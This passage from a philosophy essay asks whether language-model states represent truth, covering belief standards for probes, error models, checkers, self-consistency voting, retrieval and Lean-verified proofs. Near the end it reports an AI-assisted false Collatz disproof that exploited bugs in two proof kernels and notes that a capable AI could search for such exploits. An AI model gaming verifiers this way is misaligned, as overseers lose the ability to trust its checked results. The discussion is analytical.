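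If functions depend on recent selection, a later stage of training can replace a state's earlier function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of penguins, whose flippers no longer have the function of flight, although their ancestors' forelimbs did. A state that first developed because it helped to predict text could likewise acquire the function of making answers accurate, but only if later training rewarded it for that effect.

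The new function depends on how the answers are graded. If a program grades multiplication problems by doing the multiplication itself, an answer of 197 to 14 × 14 gets no reward, even if everyone believes it. A state that signalled correct products, and so helped the model get rewards, could therefore have the function of signalling them. When people grade answers from memory, a mistake they all share gets the full reward, as with the raters who preferred "Sydney" to "Canberra". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* concludes that later training redirects a model's states towards human beliefs, which fits grading by these raters but not by the multiplication program. Grading by people who check the records first is an intermediate case.

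The graders' approval explains all the rewards, including the mistaken ones, as if every black dot fed the frog, whether or not it was a fly. This is a problem for a defender of functions, who might reply that graders are usually right, so truth explains most of the rewards and the graders' mistakes are abnormal conditions.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that a language model borrows its connection to the world from the people who grade it. According to Cojocariu, teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms without language, which natural selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing, and it stops being convincing when training selects for suitable language. Models do differ from these organisms in this way, but a borrowed connection can still connect a model to the world. A child who learns from a parent which berries are poisonous relies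 on the parent's experience, yet the child's belief is about the berries and can be false.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent*, Ruyant treats the whole model as a tool, like a map, and argues that norms of appropriate use determine what a tool represents. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if someone tries to navigate Brussels with it. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, defined mainly by its makers. Later training adds norms, such as being helpful. On this view, people misuse a chatbot when they take its output as a direct description of the world, and fabricated answers are not defects, because the makers did not design the model to be accurate about the world.

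Some of the reasons for this view are weak. Ruyant argues that many tokens are fragments of words, which can't stand for parts of things in the world. But the letters in "Venus" don't stand for parts of the planet either, and the word still refers to it. Ruyant also counts factual constraints among those that define appropriate text. If the makers' norms require answers about Venus to be factually correct, a fabricated answer is defective by Ruyant's standard. That standard would come from the makers, however, not from the model's hidden states.

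### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for when it is useful to treat an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model is a good test case, although the results come from versions of the direction fitted to different training statements.

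The first condition is accuracy. The state should usually be right about things we expect the model to have learned, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. The direction does well on accuracy, even when it is trained on statements about numbers and tested on statements about Spanish words. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, truth coincides with rival properties such as "true and easy to verify online".

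To be coherent, the state must treat a claim and its negation as opposites, classify a claim the same way when only its wording changes, and work for combined claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Marks and Tegmark's direction is only partly coherent, because it generalised badly from one form of comparison to its opposite. Training on both forms improved it, but the consistency then came partly from the training data. Herrmann and Levinstein also note that the probes worked better at later layers as sentences became more logically complex, so one direction at one layer may not be enough.

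A state meets the third condition, uniformity, if researchers can read it in the same way on every subject. This requirement is partly practical, since a state they had to read differently for each subject would give them little help in finding out what a model believes about a new one. The direction's success on Spanish words is evidence of uniformity, but Herrmann and Levinstein treat the difference between the directions for ordinary and negated statements as weak evidence against it.

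The fourth condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are some evidence of use, but the direction for likely text also affected how the model labelled statements, and labelling statements as true or false is a narrow task. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a harder test, in which researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", then ask the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If the model now recommends the newspaper, its recommendation depends on the state.

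The direction is therefore somewhat like a belief, because its results are strong on accuracy and mixed on the other three conditions. Even a perfect score wouldn't solve the disjunction problem, because a state that tracked what most people believe could also score well on all four conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein say a separate condition for misrepresentation would be redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value to a claim. They are right about that, but their argument assumes that the state represents truth.

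When people accept a claim, its content determines whether they are wrong. Someone who accepts that a bridge opened in 1913 is wrong if it opened in 1931, even if everyone they know agrees. The same could be true of a model if its internal state plays the role of acceptance and the claim means what it does in English. The standard would then come from the claim about the bridge rather than from what training rewarded. This argument depends on whether a model's words refer to things, which is unsettled, and it needs better evidence than we have of how the model uses the state.

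### Malfunction and false belief

A belief can be false even when nothing has malfunctioned. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, describes someone who falls because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten. This person misrepresents the number of steps even though their eyes and brain are working normally. If they had counted the steps correctly and fallen because of arthritis, there would have been a malfunction but no misrepresentation.

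Some errors in language models seem closer to malfunctions. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied long, repetitive tasks such as addition and reversing a list. They imagine an ideal network with the same architecture that always gives the right answer, and define the error as

*ε* = *w*<sub>actual</sub> − *w*<sub>ideal</sub>,

where each *w* is the final list of numbers from which a network chooses its next token. If *ε* is longer than some threshold, the actual network chooses a wrong token. Small inaccuracies in attention add up as the task gets longer. With some further assumptions, the chance of completing a task of length *c* without an error is

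*a* = *γ*(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where *r* is a noise rate, *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the network can plausibly go wrong, and *γ* and Γ are standard mathematical functions. If *q* is 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). For a noise rate of 0.0001, the formula gives an accuracy of 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200.

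Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, but deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. They inferred the errors from how accuracy fell with length and did not measure hidden states, so the results support the general picture but do not show that any particular hidden state had drifted from its ideal value.

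This account defines an error as a departure from how the network should have worked. The standard seems internal to the model, but it comes from arithmetic and the task Raju and Netrapalli set, because they choose the ideal network for giving the right answers. For facts learned from text, the ideal could be a network that reproduces its training text perfectly or one that gives the true answer. If the training text always gives 1913 as the opening date of a bridge that opened in 1931, the first network would answer 1913 and the second 1931. If we take the first as the ideal, a network can give a false answer without malfunctioning, or malfunction and give a true one.

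| | The output is true | The output is false |
|---|---|---|
| The network reproduces what it learned | "1931", after training on the right date | "1913", after training on the wrong date |
| Something goes wrong in the computation | "1931", after training on the wrong date | "1932", after training on the right date |

The philosopher John Haugeland doubted that biology could support this distinction. He imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. If a healthy bird rejects a rare harmless one, Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one. Toribio disagrees and argues that the bird uses yellow as a sign of poison, and that the sign is wrong in this case even though the bird is working properly. Toribio calls this "mindless misrepresentation". The network that prints "1913" is a similar case if its states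 are about the bridge at all.

Toribio reserves the term "cognitive error" for mistakes that the thinker should have been able to avoid. For example, Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, but he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. He could work out from his other beliefs that this is false, without visiting any of the cities. Toribio also requires that such an error could belong to a stream of consciousness, and nobody has established that a language model's errors could. But a model can have a similar conflict. If the model that rates 197 as correct for 14 × 14 can also write out 14 × 10 = 140, 14 × 4 = 56 and 140 + 56 = 196, its working contradicts its rating.

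## What changes when the model can check its answer

If we connect a calculator to the model that rated 197 as the correct answer to 14 × 14, the two together can detect the mistake, because the calculator gives 196. A language model can also check an answer by searching the web, running programs or passing the answer to a second model. If we count the checker as part of the system, the difference between right and wrong answers might lie inside that system.

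### Inherited and live constraint

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Brett Reynolds, August 2026) analyses what Reynolds calls an arrangement, which is a model together with whatever prompts, records, tools, sensors and reviewers can affect its answer to a particular question. A search engine is part of the arrangement while it runs, and a reader is part of it if their objection can still lead someone to correct or withdraw the answer. Anything that can't affect the answer is excluded, since otherwise every chatbot would get credit for all of human science.

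Training gives a model inherited constraint, because people corrected what they wrote against the facts and the effects of those corrections can survive in the weights. Live constraint requires a way for the facts to affect the answer now. Reynolds compares a calibrated laboratory test that reports "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" with a text-only model that prints the same sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence would be true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory has logs and reference standards that can expose an error.

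An automatic checker used in training also affects the model's later answers only through the changes that training made to the model. The checker detects errors while it runs, but it can't catch errors in answers the model later gives without it.

According to Reynolds, an arrangement must meet five conditions to detect and repair a fresh error:

- access: changes in the relevant facts can reach the arrangement
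- detectability: it can register a conflict between those facts and its answer
- independence: the check does not simply repeat the model's mistake
- attribution: the conflict is specific enough to guide a correction
- uptake: the arrangement can improve the answer in time.

A monitor might check a thermometer against a separate standard and give correct warnings that everybody ignores. The only thing missing is uptake, meaning that someone or something acts on the warnings. Uptake can also be temporary. A chatbot may correct a mistake when a user points it out, but its weights don't change, so it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation.

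A checker's independence from the model matters even when two checkers are equally accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Checker A approves 15 of the wrong answers and rejects 5 of the right ones, so it judges 80 answers correctly. Checker B also judges 80 correctly, but it approves only 5 wrong answers and rejects 15 right ones. B finds three times as many of the model's mistakes as A. But half of each checker's rejections are mistaken, so something else has to determine whether the model or the checker is right when they disagree.

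Reynolds predicts that, of two equally accurate checkers with the same information, the one that shares fewer of the model's errors will be more useful for correcting it. Reynolds also predicts that searching medical records and guidelines will help with questions those documents answer, while a measuring tool will help with questions about a patient's present condition. Neither prediction has been tested on real systems. Reynolds has tried the proposed analysis only on simulated data, with the effects of each check built in. The medical prediction also follows from a simpler theory, since any system should do better with the information a question requires. For now, the five conditions are more useful as a checklist than as an established theory of when models get things right.

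### Asking the model again

One check, called self-consistency, uses only the model. A program draws several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. The method relies on wrong answers tending to differ from one another.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned disagreement into a score. They drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. In the version of the method that needs only the text of the answers, the score is

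semantic entropy = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*,

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*.

Suppose a model that never learned when the bridge opened is asked for the date ten times. It answers "1931", the correct year, five times, "1928" three times and "1935" twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.03. A model whose training text always gave the wrong date answers "1913" all ten times, and its entropy is 0. A model that learned the right date and answers "1931" all ten times also has an entropy of 0. We can use the score to identify the model that is guessing, but not to tell the other two apart.

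Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for a measure based on wording. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for errors that vary arbitrarily, as when a model sometimes names the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. They acknowledge that it doesn't help with systematic errors. It can also raise false alarms, as it did when some answers gave a television service's full launch date and others gave only the year.

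Repeated errors may become a larger share of the problem as models improve. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied two Qwen3 models that can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first, with the same weights. Althoubi drew eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match:

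*C* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *n<sub>a</sub>*(*n<sub>a</sub>* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n<sub>a</sub>* is how many of them give the answer *a*. If there are five wrong answers, of which three are the same and two are unique, *C* is 6/20, or 0.3. If all five are the same, it is 1.

Reasoning raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. It also made the models much more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average. Reasoning prevented many errors, but asking again was less likely to reveal the ones that remained.

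*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 97.4 per cent on 77 official questions, with or without a majority vote over five answers. On a further 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of its first answers and changed none from right to wrong.

Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70 per cent. A majority vote over nine answers will be right only about 10 per cent of the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems tested.

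Agreement between samples is a kind of coherence, and samples can agree on a wrong answer just as beliefs can be coherent but false. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive but weak relationship between agreement and correctness, with a correlation below 0.6 in all twelve of its tests.

### A second opinion, and what it shares with the first

A different model may not repeat the same mistake. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of them.

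They then had a second model read the first model's answers and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.83, and one on the larger Llama's states had 0.87. The states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse than Qwen's on their own, but combining the two raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, so the smaller Llama's states added information that Qwen's probe had missed.

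Models from different developers can still learn the same misconception from similar text. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that confident errors recur in models from different providers. A second model is therefore much more useful for catching mistakes that only the first makes than for catching myths that both have learned.

*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of scoring answers that comes with a statistical guarantee. If a user decides in advance to keep only answers scoring 0.1 or less, the chance of keeping any wrong answer is at most 10 per cent. This holds even if the program that estimates correctness is poor, though a poor program tends to reject more good answers. But the method compares new answers with earlier ones that an observer has labelled, and the guarantee assumes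 that the new questions are of the same kind as the earlier ones. If the observer's labels are wrong, the guarantee only covers agreement with those labels.

### Looking it up and running the code

With retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that the model writes its answer from these documents without any change to its weights.

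A model that can search can give different answers in the two histories of Keir Starmer, because it reads that Andy Burnham is prime minister in one and that Starmer still is in the other. But if the news site has not yet reported the change, the model retrieves the same text in both histories and gives the same answer. A model with search depends on its source in the same way that a model alone depends on its training text.

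Reynolds lists other ways retrieval can fail. The search index may be out of date, the program may cut a document in half, or it may select a passage that shares the question's wording but doesn't answer it. In each case, the model can be faithful to the passage and still give a wrong answer that includes a citation.

Running code is a more direct check. Suppose a model writes a function that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, then tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. The function passes all three tests but wrongly classes 2100 as a leap year, because century years are leap years only if divisible by 400. If the model also wrote the tests, it may have used the same mistaken rule to work out the expected results, and then even a test of 2100 would pass. The check would then fail Reynolds's independence condition.

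A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. In early 2026, an AI system converted zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte, returns the original data. Leonardo de Moura (2026) displayed the full theorem in a talk titled *Lean*. It is slightly narrower than his description in an earlier talk, also titled *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), where he said that the proof covered "every possible input". The proof establishes far more than any set of tests could, but it doesn't show that the compressed file is smaller. Two functions that left every file unchanged would satisfy a theorem of the same form.

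### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the strongest case for bringing the check inside the system, because a computer can verify every step of a proof without observing the world. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, on one line in the complex plane. If true, this would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

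On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had established that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid.

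A program called the kernel checks validity. It accepts a step only if the step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. For instance, it accepts "B" from "if A then B" and "A", but it does not accept "A" from "if A then B" and "B". How plausible an argument sounds doesn't affect the result. So a model that often makes mistakes can still produce a trustworthy proof, as long as the kernel rejects its failed attempts.

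*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an outside check in which Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files. The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, written independently in another programming language, checked nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda checked the full proof in less than half an hour.

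These checks establish that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and rules, which are slightly stronger than the usual foundations. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that, for a broad class of statements about numbers, Lean can prove exactly what standard set theory can prove with the added assumption of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. No kernel can show that its starting assumptions are true, though few mathematicians would doubt the Riemann hypothesis for this reason.

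### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel also can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

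People would notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone typed "*n* < 0" instead of "*n* ≥ 3", no natural number would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof unrelated to Fermat's theorem.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is very small. The formal statement predates the proof. It comes from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts in Lean and number theory examined it carefully. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement.

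Other results need more care. Xena reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its recent theorems, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

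A checked proof may also differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. This mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem if its formal statement is right, but readers can't treat the Lean check as evidence that the written argument works.

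### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it, but it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a different bug in each program.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed through a proof assistant's kernel, and compares using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. But De Moura argues that independent checkers are still useful, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. His argument is stronger for accidental errors than for deliberate ones, since two programs will rarely make the same mistake by chance,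 but a capable AI system can search for a proof that exploits bugs in both.

Lean's developers have since added a kernel called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if the set theory behind it is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that faults in the software used to build con-leche could still cause errors, so a second version runs on different software. The official Lean kernel checked that proof about con-leche, so the checks are not fully independent. But both versions also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and all these programs could be wrong about it only through an extraordinary coincidence of faults.

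### Better access to the same facts

If a chatbot printed "The Riemann hypothesis is true" in 2024, its answer was already right, although nobody could prove it yet. The proof and the checks in November 2026 gave people a reason to accept the sentence, but did not make it true.

The same holds for claims about the world. Suppose a laboratory's reference standard is contaminated, so that every instrument reads 3.2 mg of lead for a sample that contains 2.9 mg. The model, the instruments and the records could all be in the same state as in a world where the sample really contains 3.2 mg. The argument from the two histories therefore applies to the model, instruments and records together, as long as the lead itself is not included. More checks make such a coincidence less likely but not impossible.

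If we count the model's tools as part of the system, the system contains some of the facts that make its answers right. This is the case when the model says "The program returned 196" or "The search result names Burnham", just as it is when Llama correctly says that it has 32 layers. It is also the case for "This code contains a proof from Lean's axioms". A philosopher who thinks mathematical truth is nothing more than provability could add that the proof makes the theorem itself true. But users mostly want to know things like who is prime minister or how much lead is in the water, and a search result or instrument reading doesn't make an answer to those questions right.

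Checking matters more to whether anything in the system represents correctness. A kernel's verdict is about whether a proof is valid because people built the kernel to detect invalid proofs, just as a lamp can signal a disagreement between a thermometer's two sensors. The verdict can also be wrong, as in July 2026, when two kernels accepted the disproof of the Collatz conjecture without making the conjecture false.
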